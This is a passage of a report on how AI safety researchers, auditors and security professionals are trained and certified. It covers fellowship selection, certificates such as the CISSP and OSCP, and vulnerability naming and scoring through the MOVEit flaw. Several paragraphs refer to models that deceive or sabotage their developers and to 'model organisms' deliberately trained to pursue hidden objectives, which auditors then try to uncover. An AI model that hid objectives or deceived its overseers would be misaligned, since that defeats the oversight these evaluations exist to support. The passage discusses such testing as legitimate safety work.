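*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes MATS as the largest and best known of the technical programmes. It lasts ten to twelve weeks, and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126 (5.7%) received offers. A language model screened out the clearly unsuitable applications and scored the rest, and mentors then ranked the people who had applied to work with them. MATS's *How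 has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications rose from 878 for the seventh cohort to 2,210 for the tenth.

ARENA, a bootcamp in London, teaches the engineering skills that such projects require. Its summer 2026 course ran for five weeks. Of 571 applicants, about 35 received offers, 27 started and 26 finished. After an optional first week on neural networks, participants spent a week each on the internal workings of models, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations, then ended with a project. Six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up when the course ended, but all six had secured them before it began. Participants estimated that they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn the material alone.

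SPAR is the easiest of these programmes to combine with a job or a degree because it is part-time and remote. It lasts three months and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. A person's chances depend heavily on how many projects they apply for. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives autumn 2025 acceptance rates of 13% for people who applied to one or two projects and 33% for those who applied to six to ten. The number of applications also varied between projects, with one drawing 249 and another five.

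Anthropic's fellowship seems to be the hardest to enter. Larkin repeats an estimate from the online forum LessWrong that it accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. Fellows work for four months on a question that Anthropic's researchers proposed, with about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full time.

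| Programme | Length | Selection | Supervision | Where people go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, full time | 5.7% received offers | About 100 mentors for 120 fellows | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in alignment, transparency or security |
| ARENA | 5 weeks, full time | About 6% received offers | Teaching assistants and work in pairs | Research programmes and safety jobs |
| SPAR | 3 months, part time | 13–33%, by number of applications | Mentors give 2–10 hours a week | A demo day that safety organisations attend |
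| Anthropic fellowship | 4 months, full time | About 1.6%, second-hand estimate | Anthropic researchers | Over 35% join Anthropic |
| Constellation's Astra fellowship | 5 months, full time | Open to people new to AI safety | Mentors and research managers | Over 80% of the first cohort work in AI safety |

The career figures come from the programmes themselves and are weak evidence of what the training added. People who win a place against twenty others would often have found work in the field anyway. MATS considers its 2025 alumni survey biased towards successful and engaged alumni. In that survey, 32 alumni said the programme had helped by improving their skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 mentioned connections and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. Much of a fellowship's value, then, comes from making newcomers known to employers, as the hacker conferences once did.

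Security professionals have separate routes, which resemble the bridge between plant engineers and IT staff. OffSec, a security training company, sells employers a programme for turning their existing staff into AI red-teamers. *Introducing the AI Red Teaming Upskill Program* (2026) explains that a placement test determines which of six stages each learner starts at. The first four stages cover computing basics, attacks on websites, cloud systems and movement through a company's network, and only the last two cover AI. An experienced penetration tester could skip much of this. Optional four-hour assessments, with a pass mark of 70% of the objectives, check whether a learner is ready to move up, and the last stage ends with a practical lab. The order of the stages fits Sinha and colleagues' view of AI red-teaming as a branch of ordinary red-teaming. The programme prepares people to attack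 products that contain a model, but not to find out whether the model deceives its developers.

Other bridging programmes focus on the most capable AI systems. AISB's *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* offered experienced security staff seven days on the risks of frontier AI, and the *Heron AI Security Fellowship* places them in small, mostly remote research teams for four months. M3, which Larkin added to the map in November 2026, is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. It came out of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for people who build AI safety organisations. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, the residency took its first cohort in 2026, so M3 is too new to have a track record. Its focus on senior people is sensible, though, because they are hard to find in both fields.

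### Researchers or auditors

Examining an AI company takes more than research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the work as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need secure access to non-public information, and they examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. If NIST wrote this up as a work role, the tasks would presumably include testing models, checking records, interviewing staff, protecting trade secrets and writing findings that the company may dispute.

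The fellowships select for something else. In summer 2026, MATS gave applicants to its empirical track, by far the largest, a score made up as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS multiplied the research part by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to the projects they wanted. Suppose a security tester earns 8 out of 10 for research, 7 for technical execution and 9 for soft skills. With directly relevant experience, the total is 7.8. If MATS rates the experience as distant, the research part falls from 4.0 to 2.4 and the total to 6.2. This is a reasonable way to pick people who will finish a research project in ten weeks, but soft skills count for only 15%, so it is a poor way to find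 people who can get clear answers from a reluctant engineer.

None of the five tracks that MATS offered that summer was for auditing. The nearest was technical governance, with 20 offers. USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks at Anthropic for January 2027, and none of those is for auditing either. Two of them concern the performance of machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning. ARENA spends one week on evaluations, in which participants learn to describe a threat, generate test questions and build tests for AI agents with Inspect, AISI's testing software. Their average confidence in the subject rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10. Some still wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including baselines and statistical significance, and an auditor would need that guidance more than almost anything else in the course.

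So the programmes are designed to produce researchers more than auditors, but their career figures don show how many graduates become auditors anyway. MATS reports that 75% of its earlier alumni work in alignment, transparency and security, a category that includes both people who examine AI companies and people who work for them. Constellation gives more detail on Astra's first cohort, whose employers include METR, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

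The emphasis on research is defensible. Nobody has a settled procedure for testing whether a model would sabotage its developers, so an evaluator often has to invent the test, and someone trained only to follow a checklist would be little use. But a penetration-testing firm gives its juniors technical exercises and then years of supervised work for clients. AI fellows get the technical training and write a paper. They can get supervised client work only at the few organisations that examine AI companies, and over a third of past Anthropic fellows went to work for a company that those organisations examine.

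The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), which covers the checking of AI systems more broadly, says that professionalising a field usually involves training or certification and can also bring codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. An audit apprenticeship would depend on the standard practices, because a senior auditor can't easily correct a junior's work without some agreement on what correct work looks like.

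### Whether mentors limit growth

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said there were plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Even with funding, a senior researcher can guide only so many beginners before the quality drops. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, and they rely on references from colleagues they trust. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close guidance. AI tools were making matters worse for juniors, who tended to accept bad code that an experienced engineer would have rejected.

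These were impressions from interviews, and some large organisations instead had people able to supervise but couldn't get approval for new posts. The MATS selection figures are also ambiguous. Mentors reviewed 804 applicants and ranked 189, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on the waiting list. The waiting list suggests mentors had more acceptable candidates than places. But they left more than 600 people unranked, and some must have been a poor fit for the project or not good enough. SPAR reports more plainly that its mentors often have more strong applicants than they can take.

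The supply of mentors probably limits growth, because the programmes use so many of them. MATS has roughly one mentor for every 1.2 fellows. SPAR gets round this by seeking less experienced mentors, at about the level of a late doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so that this year's fellow can supervise next year's. The supply then grows with each cohort, with some loss of quality. In an earlier MATS survey, 72% of alumni rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. The mentors who helped least generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

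The security field avoided some of this bottleneck with exercises that need no teacher to mark them. AI red-teaming exercises can work the same way when the goal is concrete, such as extracting a hidden password, and OffSec already grades its learners by objectives achieved. Alignment evaluation exercises are harder to mark because when a trainee finds no sign of deception, the model may be honest or the test may be bad, and it takes an expert to judge which is more likely. ARENA's participants complained that the evaluation exercises gave them less immediate feedback about whether they were on track than the exercises in earlier weeks.

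A partial solution is to plant the flaw. Researchers already build "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that others can study them. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. A set of models, some with a planted flaw and some without, would work much like a practice range, since the instructor knows the answer and can count false alarms as well as misses. Trainees would learn to find the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant, which may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Capture-the-flag contests have the same limitation, but they still produced a great many security testers.

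## Certificates for individuals and what they show

Certificates give employers evidence of skill that they can use without knowing the field. A hospital's personnel department, for example, can do little with a capture-the-flag score, even one that impresses other hackers. The National Academies committee thought certificates were most useful to small organisations, which often have no manager able to judge an applicant's skill. Some certificates record only that the holder passed a test at the end of a course, and these last for life. Others, such as the CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional), expire unless the holder renews them, and the issuer can withdraw them. The committee called this second kind certifications.

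### How ISC2 makes the CISSP

ISC2 starts from its Common Body of Knowledge, an outline of subject areas, or domains. The outline had ten domains when iTnews' *Defending the CISSP* described it and now has eight, including risk management, network security and writing secure software.

A job task analysis links the outline to real work. A panel of practitioners lists the tasks that security workers do, and a larger group rates how often each task comes up and how much it matters. The ratings determine how much of the exam each domain gets. If security workers spend more time on cloud services than before, the next exam should have more questions about cloud services. Volunteers who hold the certificate write the questions, and ISC2 tries out new ones on candidates without counting the answers toward their scores.

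According to ANSI, the US standards institute, the exam gives candidates three hours to answer between 100 and 150 questions, and the computer adjusts the difficulty to how well each person is doing. The fee is $749. Candidates also need five years of relevant work, though a degree can replace one of those years. Someone who passes without the experience becomes an Associate of ISC2 and has six years to get it. Holders renew every three years by collecting 120 credits for activities such as courses and webinars, so renewal doesn't show that they could still pass the exam. ISC2 can revoke the certificate of anyone who knowingly breaks its code of ethics.

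ANSI's accreditation board reviews ISC2 every five years against ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for organisations that certify people. In 2004, ISC2 became the first information security certifier to gain this accreditation. The board checks whether the exam reflects the job analysis, whether the scoring is fair and whether certificate holders keep learning. It does not assess how well holders do their jobs. Accreditation is therefore good evidence that ISC2 makes the exam carefully, but much weaker evidence that people who pass are better at security.

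A certificate's subject matter also limits what an employer can infer from it. *A Framework for Mapping Organisational Workforce Knowledge Profile in Cyber Security* (2024) compared the CISSP syllabus with CyBOK, an academic summary of the field. The syllabus included topics from almost every broad category, but human, organisational and regulatory topics dominated. That balance suits a security manager, but a company hiring someone to test its payment system by trying to break into it would need other evidence.

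### An exam in which the candidate breaks in

OffSec's OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional) provides some evidence of practical skill. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes the OSCP as a 24-hour practical test of penetration testing, and the CISSP exam as mostly informational.

OSCP candidates take the exam on a practice network while a supervisor watches by webcam. In the current version, three separate machines are worth 20 points each, half for getting in and half for taking full control, and a group of linked Windows machines is worth another 40. The pass mark is 70, so a candidate who takes full control of all three separate machines still needs points from the linked group. Candidates then have another day to write a report, and they lose points if a reader could not repeat the attacks from it.

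An employer can infer from a pass that the holder once broke into several unfamiliar machines under time pressure and explained how. The exam does not show how the holder behaves on a live system, where a careless scan can stop a gas pipeline, or with a client who disputes the findings. The original OSCP never expired, but since late 2024 OffSec has also issued the OSCP+, which lasts three years.

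Other certifiers have moved towards practical tests. In Nextgov's *Feds Already Knew It's Too Soon for Cyber Workforce Standards* (2013), a NIST official said that even certification bodies had begun to stress hands-on skill. ISACA, an association for auditors and security managers, later introduced a certificate for security analysts whose exam included laboratory exercises. ISACA had a reason to do this, since 73% of respondents to its own survey named hands-on experience as a main factor in judging applicants, while 38% named credentials.

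### How the Defense Department created demand

For many workers, a certificate was an advantage until the US Defense Department made it a job requirement. The department issued Directive 8570 in August 2004, followed by a detailed manual, *Information Assurance Workforce Improvement Program* (2005). Anyone performing security functions had to meet the training and certification requirements to have privileged access, which lets a person control a system instead of just using it.

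The rule covered soldiers, civilian staff, local employees at foreign bases and contractors, including people for whom security was only a side duty. IDA (2011), a research institute that advised the department, explains that a narrower rule could have covered only those who spent most of their time on security.

The manual divided jobs into technical and management categories, each with three levels, and required workers to hold an approved certificate for the level of their job. A council of officials could add or remove approved certificates. The National Academies committee wrote that the directive required the CISSP, but the CISSP was one of several approved certificates. The list still gave certifiers a large group of customers who could not easily go without a certificate.

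Civilian employers ask for certificates too. *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025) analysed advertisements from four job sites and found that employers expected some professional certificate in 50.2% of them. The CISSP and ISACA's certificate for security managers came up most often. How much of this demand began with the Defense Department is unknown.

There is little research on whether the mandate made the department's staff better at security. *Analysis of Management VS. Technical Personnel Perceptions of the Effectiveness* (2014) studied a single Defense Department site on the US west coast. The participants, who were among the people the mandate was supposed to improve, agreed that newcomers needed to learn the basics, but found the required training of limited use and thought the mandate had done little to build a body of experts. The study recorded their opinions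 and did not measure anybody's work.

The department cancelled the directive in August 2015 with its *DoDD 8140.01* (2015), but did not issue the manual that put the new system into practice until February 2023. The department's *DoD 8570 Information Assurance (IA) Program Transition to DoD 8140 CWQP* (2024) explains the change to the new system, which assigns each position one or more work roles, similar to those in the NICE Framework, at a basic, intermediate or advanced level.

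For example, a security control assessor, who checks whether a system's protections work, can meet the first part of the basic requirement with a suitable degree, a military course or one of several certificates. Above the basic level, the CISSP is one of eleven certificates that count. Whichever route people take, they must then show on the job that they can do the work, and they need at least 20 hours of further training every year. The department took nearly twenty years to stop requiring a certificate and require demonstrated ability instead. In August 2024 contractors were still under the old rules, pending a change in procurement law.

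### When to turn an occupation into a profession

In 2013 the US government considered going further and professionalising security work nationwide. The Department of Homeland Security paid for a study, *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013), by the National Research Council, then the operating arm of the National Academies. The study committee, quoted earlier, held three workshops and heard "almost every imaginable point of view".

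The National Academies' *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity* concluded that security was too broad and varied to treat as one occupation or profession, and was changing too quickly for the rigid rules professions usually have. It set two conditions for professionalising any single occupation within the field. First, the occupation should have well-defined characteristics, such as stable knowledge, a stable role, a career ladder and agreed ethics, though it need not have all four. Second, there should be credible evidence of a deficiency in the workforce and a convincing argument that the proposed measure would fix that deficiency. The benefits must also outweigh the drawbacks.

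One drawback of certificates is that they can shut people out. Exams and degrees take money and time, and some of the best security workers taught themselves. The committee added that professional status can attract people to a field as well as keep them from it, and that new rules can push out people who have already moved into security from other IT jobs. An employer may also trust a certificate too much and reject a better candidate who lacks one. Some workshop participants left certificates off their CVs because they thought certain employers would hold the certificates against them.

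Certification can also leave people with outdated knowledge. A standard can be out of date by the time it is published, and people who have passed an exam have less reason to learn anything it left out. The committee suggested testing fundamentals, dividing the field into narrow specialties, updating exams faster and requiring people to renew their certificates.

It found wide agreement for only one specialty, digital forensics, which is the recovery of evidence from computers for use in court. Law and procedure define that work narrowly, and a certificate with periodic renewal seemed suitable. Even there, two government organisations had opposite policies. One wanted all its examiners certified so that courts would believe them. The other discouraged certificates because a capable examiner might fail an exam, and a lawyer could use that failure to attack their testimony.

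### The certifiers' replies

The argument had started three years earlier, in 2010, when a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that the existing certificates created "a dangerously false sense of security" and proposed a board of examiners. Kubota reported for Federal News Radio that ISC2 responded by surveying 700 security professionals. Of these, 69% said that a government-run board would not close the gap between certificates and the skills that jobs needed, though many of the 700 had presumably paid for certificates themselves. ISC2's director, Hord Tipton, said that "licensing is trying to solve the wrong problem" and wanted to build on the existing system.

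Certifiers could accept the 2013 report more easily because it did not interfere with their business. CompTIA, which sells entry-level certificates, replied in *Professionalizing the National Cyber-Workforce* that it had concerns about some details but thought the report supported the government's work on the NICE Framework, which matches certificates to skills. ISC2 does not seem to have answered the report directly, but that December (ISC)² (2013), as the association then wrote its name, asked the government to extend the Directive 8570 model to every agency. In the survey behind this request, over half of government respondents said they had too few security workers mainly because conditions did not allow more posts, which a certificate requirement would not have created.

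Franklin Reeder, who co-wrote the 2010 commission's report on the workforce, objected most sharply in FedTech's *The Case for Professionalizing Cybersecurity* (2014). He argued that people could have said the same about medicine in the early twentieth century, and that waiting for security to stabilise was dangerous. But the human body stayed the same while early doctors studied it, whereas what security workers study keeps changing. Reeder is more convincing when he criticises the early certificates for relying on knowledge tests and unmonitored experience, and asks employers to insist on proof of success in the role.

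Sean Kern, who taught at the National Defense University, wanted a body like the American Medical Association that could grant and revoke licences. He expected certifiers to be the hardest part, because "people want to make money", and complained that a worker might need three or four certificates to cover one specialty (Sternstein, 2014, *Should You Need a License to Practice Cybersecurity?*).

### Whether certificates predict performance

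A researcher could test whether a certificate predicts performance by giving holders and non-holders the same realistic work and comparing their results, adjusting for experience. Almost no such research exists for security certificates. The 2020 paper on concept inventories reported no known scientific study of the properties of the CISSP, the OSCP or several similar exams. The 2013 committee left out performance assessment because nobody at its workshops had raised it.

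The most useful numbers come from an experiment on a different question. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers asked each person for at least ten hours of work. They scored every confirmed flaw and added up the results:

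score for one flaw = difficulty of finding it + difficulty of exploiting it + severity

Severity ran from 1 to 8. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it did not gain the exploitation points and had a fifth of them subtracted from the score. A critical flaw with a severity of 8, rated 3 for finding and 3 for exploiting, was worth 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points if exploited and 3 − 0.6 + 8 = 10.4 if only confirmed.

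Four of the ten human participants had listed the OSCP, a practical certificate, in a questionnaire. They scored 68.4, 65.0, 26.4 and 25.4, ranking fourth, fifth, ninth and tenth. The best human score was 111.4. Among the four who listed the OSCP, the highest score was 2.7 times the lowest on the same network.

The scores suggest that an employer choosing between two OSCP holders would want to know much more about them. Four people are far too few to show that the OSCP is worthless, and the study was not designed to show that. Others may have held the certificate without listing it. All ten were working professionals, so the comparison excludes the people a certificate is supposed to screen out.

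Lin and colleagues call certificates reliable indicators of competence, citing surveys in which employers prefer certified staff and pay them more, but these surveys only show what employers believe. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Career Accelerator* (2026) reports that 67% of respondents found vendor-neutral certificates (those not tied to one company's products) very impactful on their careers, and that many said they did their jobs better. This evidence has a similar weakness. Respondents were rating themselves, and a certificate can help a career simply because half of job adverts ask for one.

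In other occupations, scores on job-knowledge tests and work samples generally correlate moderately with performance ratings, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4. A well-made security exam probably also predicts performance to some extent, but nobody seems to have published the correlation.

A written exam shows what a person knows, but that knowledge is worth less to an employer if an AI program can answer the same questions. *CyberCertBench* (2026) tested 11 language models on certification-style questions against the 80% pass mark typical of professional exams. The best models consistently reached that mark on questions about Cisco networks, but only one passed on a specialised industrial security standard, with 81%. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the leading ones.

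Practical exams have the same problem. The best AI agent in Lin and colleagues' experiment scored 95.2 and outscored nine of the ten professionals, though it reported more false alarms. An exam may soon have to test whether a person can direct such agents and catch their mistakes.

### What the AI certificates test

Certifiers have responded to AI with new certificates. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, introduced its AI certificate in 2024, and most of the others followed in 2025 and 2026. The technology news site TechSpective reported that EC-Council, the company behind the Certified Ethical Hacker certificate, had launched four at once in the largest expansion of its range in 25 years.

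| Certificate | What the exam tests |
|---|---|
| IAPP, AI Governance Professional | Law, standards and the governance of AI development and use; multiple choice |
| ISACA, Advanced in AI Audit | Auditing an organisation's AI governance, operations and controls; multiple choice, for qualified auditors |
| ISACA, Advanced in AI Security Management | Managing AI risk and security controls; multiple choice, for holders of the CISSP or ISACA's equivalent |
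| CompTIA, SecAI+ | Protecting AI systems, using AI in security work and governance; multiple choice and simulated tasks |
| OffSec, AI Red Teamer | Attacking systems built on AI models; practical |
| EC-Council, Certified Offensive AI Security Professional | Attacking systems built on language models |
| EC-Council, the other three | General AI literacy; running AI programmes; governance and ethics |

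These exams mostly extend existing trades, such as auditing and penetration testing, to AI. None of them appears to treat alignment evaluation as a subject in its own right. A question about deceptive models could come up under a broad heading such as AI risk, but a candidate could answer it without being able to design a test that a deceptive model would fail. ISACA's audit certificate comes closest to examining an AI company, since its holders should know how to check records and controls. They would still need someone else to judge whether the company's test for sabotage was any good.

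EC-Council's founder, Jay Bavisi, told TechSpective about a trial at a large insurance company in which human testers found 5 flaws and an AI system found 37. He used it to argue for training people in AI. The anecdote comes from someone whose company sells training, but if it is typical, a certificate in attacking systems by hand will lose value quickly.

### Alignment evaluation and the 2013 criteria

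Applying the 2013 criteria to alignment evaluation as it stood in December 2026 shows fairly clearly whether somebody should create the missing certificate.

| Criterion | Alignment evaluation |
|---|---|
| Stable knowledge and skills | Mostly absent. AISI expanded its sabotage tests within five months. Statistics and experimental design change more slowly |
| Stable role and boundaries | Absent. The same AISI team breaks safeguards and evaluates alignment |
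| Career ladder | Partial. Fellowships lead to first jobs, but the later steps are informal |
| Agreed ethical standards | Partial. METR and Apollo Research have their own policies, and an association of evaluators has a standard for independence |
| Evidence of a deficiency | Present. Employers report too few senior people, and critics doubt evaluators' independence |

The occupation hardly meets the first condition. It meets the second only in part, because the deficiencies are real but an exam would not fix them. A test of knowledge cannot produce senior researchers or end evaluators' ties to AI companies. Requiring five years' experience, as the CISSP does, would exclude most of the people now doing the work.

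False certainty would also be a larger risk than in ordinary security. The officials and board members most likely to rely on the certificate could not judge an evaluation for themselves, so they would be the least likely to notice if the certificate meant little.

An enforceable code of conduct fits the problem better. The National Academies committee thought such codes had few drawbacks, and a code could require individual evaluators to disclose ties and step aside from some cases. Enforcing it would require an association with the power to expel members, but setting one up is much easier than agreeing on a body of knowledge. Accrediting whole organisations is another option, with its own history in security.

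One part of the work, investigating incidents, may be narrow enough for an exam fairly soon. An investigator has to preserve the transcripts, work out what the model did and in what order, and keep a record that a court would accept. This resembles digital forensics, the one specialty the committee thought was ready.

The models with planted flaws that would suit trainees could also be used in a practical exam, much as OSCP candidates attack machines with planted weaknesses. The examiner would have to keep training new models, because candidates would share the answers. Before anyone relied on the results, it would be worth checking whether people who pass find more flaws in real models than people who fail, which security never properly did for its own exams.

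## Shared names, categories and scores for flaws

Two testers can compare their findings only if they can tell when they have found the same flaw. In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, Mann and Christey (1999) described how their employer, the MITRE Corporation, could not do this with its own security tools. MITRE is a non-profit company that does technical work for the US government. A flaw found in 1991 let intruders into NFS, a system for sharing files across a network. One product listed it as "nfs-guess", another listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check", and CERT/CC covered it in an advisory along with other flaws. For NFS problems as a whole, one scanner ran 13 tests, one database returned 20 entries and another returned 4. Nobody could say how many flaws there were without reading every description. A different flaw had ten names, according to Route Fifty's *Mitre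 publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000).

Matching names by hand quickly gets harder as the number of databases grows, because each pair needs its own translation table. With n databases there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 databases need 190 tables. If every database refers to one shared list, 20 tables are enough. Mann and Christey accepted that translating through a shared list would lose some precision.

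Mann and Christey wanted each entry in a shared list of flaws to have only a unique name and a short description. Other researchers were trying to build full classifications of flaws, but Mann and Christey doubted that people could agree even on how to record which operating systems a flaw affected. They took chemistry as their precedent, where Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev's periodic table. They also thought the list would probably need a neutral keeper, since many vendors treated their own lists as property.

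MITRE published the list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), that September with 321 entries. Vendors were in no hurry to use it. *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (Doty, 1999) quotes Marcus Ranum, the sceptic about hacker consultancies, whose company sold intrusion detection software. Ranum said CVE might be a good start, but he would have had to add over 500 entries to cover his product's alerts, and he expected other vendors to "wait and see". Vendors eventually adopted it, and by 2025 more than 460 organisations, many of them software makers, could issue CVE numbers, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025).

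### One flaw through four systems

MOVEit Transfer is a program that organisations use to exchange large files. In May 2023 a criminal group called CL0P began breaking into it through a flaw that its maker did not know about. FBI and CISA (2023) describe how the group installed a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder control a server through web requests, and used it to steal data from MOVEit databases. (CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.)

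The flaw's number is CVE-2023-34362. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds detail to CVE entries. Its entry *CVE-2023-34362* (2023) lists five fixed versions of the program and lists all earlier ones as vulnerable. An administrator can tell whether a server is exposed by checking its version number.

Another MITRE list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts flaws by the kind of mistake behind them. SIRP's *CVE-2023-34362* (2023) lists the MOVEit flaw as CWE-89, or SQL injection. A program with this weakness puts a visitor's text into a database command without checking it, so the visitor can add their own commands. Known methods prevent this whole type of flaw, so a team that keeps producing CWE-89 flaws knows what training it needs.

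MITRE ATT&CK catalogues what intruders do, whichever flaw they use. It classifies CL0P's way in as T1190, exploiting a public-facing application, and the web shell as T1505.003. Intruders' methods remain in use after individual flaws are fixed. FBI and CISA connect the same group to campaigns against two other file-transfer products, one in 2020 and 2021 and one in early 2023. The agencies therefore told organisations to install the patch and test their defences against the listed techniques, HealthITSecurity reported.

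Flaws have started to get multiple names again. The MOVEit flaw, CVE-2023-34362, is also GCVE-0-2023-34362 in GCVE's *CVE-2023-34362*, VU76765 in Cybersecurity Help's *#VU76765 SQL injection in MOVEit Transfer*, and EUVD-2023-38442 in a European database that Tenable's *CVE-2023-34362* (2023) links to. So far this does little harm, because all of these entries refer back to the CVE number.

### How the flaw scored 9.8

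The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a description of a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, the association of incident response teams, owns it. Under version 3.1, a scorer first describes how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it allows. An attacker could reach the MOVEit flaw over the internet without special conditions, an account or any action by a user. The damage was high for all three properties security people try to protect: confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system works).

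Each of these answers has a fixed value. High damage to one property counts as 0.56, which leaves 0.44, and the formula multiplies the three remainders together:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8

The four factors in the second line stand for network access, low complexity, no privileges and no user action. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* caps the total at 10. If a victim had to click on something first, the last factor would drop from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. If the flaw let an attacker read everything but change nothing, the score would be 7.5, which is "high" but below the "critical" band that starts at 9. CL0P mainly wanted to read data, so a flaw scoring 7.5 would have been nearly as useful to it.

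Version 4.0, which FIRST published in 2023, describes flaws in more detail. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that version 4.0 distinguishes flaws that only require a victim to open a page from those that require the victim to do something unusual. The new version also scores damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* lists four groups of measures, including one for current threats. An expert ranking of 270 groups of similar flaws replaces the simple formula, and a calculator looks up the nearest group and adjusts the result. The MOVEit flaw scores 9.3 under version 4.0, compared with 10 under version 2 and 9.8 under version 3.1.

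When version 3.1 of CVSS came out, SecurityWeek reported that specialists in healthcare and industrial systems had long complained of misleading scores. A flaw that can switch off an office printer may have the same base score as one that can switch off an infusion pump. Scorers can adjust for local conditions using the extra measures in FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide*, but public databases mostly show only the base score. Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) that nobody had properly justified the formula itself.

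Individual scorers are also inconsistent over time. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder and colleagues asked 59 CVSS users to rate ordinary software flaws that they had already rated in an earlier survey. Even with written definitions in front of them, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time.

The most common mistake with severity scores is to treat them as the chance of an attack. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a finding by the security company VulnCheck that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws. FIRST publishes a separate score, EPSS, which estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited in the next 30 days. SIRP lists an EPSS score of 94% for the MOVEit flaw. A security team with time for only ten patches this week needs both the severity score and the EPSS score to choose which flaws to fix.

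### What the lists cost to run

In *VDB Woes*, Jericho (2026) names two main difficulties in maintaining a list of public flaws: analysing each flaw takes people time, and the work never ends and keeps taking longer.

NVD fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up. NIST (2026) reported in April that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog still grew. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes a NIST computer scientist who told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there". NIST now analyses new flaws only if they meet its priority criteria, and it has set aside the whole backlog from before March 2026.

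It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that issued the number had already scored the flaw. That organisation is often the software's maker, so for many flaws the only score will come from a company with a reason to keep it low.

AI has made the backlog harder to clear. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, reported that the year's total had passed 67,000 by mid-September 2026 and that forecasters expected 96,000 by the end of December. The total passed that figure in mid-November. Cornelißen gives one count of 97,664 on 14 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, and cites a VulnCheck researcher who attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reported that NIST asked the public in August how to modernise the database for AI-assisted research.

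Some of the new entries describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. One had the maximum severity score of 10. A CVE number lets people refer to the same flaw, but it has never guaranteed that anyone checked the flaw exists.

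Funding has been CVE's other weak point. The US government has always been its only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*, which recommends that other countries share the cost and the control. In April 2025 MITRE disclosed that its contract to run CVE was about to expire. CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months at the last minute, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025). By then rival organisations were already forming, according to CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*. In January 2026 officials told CVE's board to expect "no funding cliff in March", longform.social (2026) reported.

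Mann and Christey had good reasons for wanting a single neutral keeper, but if that keeper fails, everyone who relies on it is affected at once. Any AI equivalent would have to choose between this risk and the risks of having no single keeper, and it would need a budget for analysts from the start.

### Vocabularies for attacks on AI

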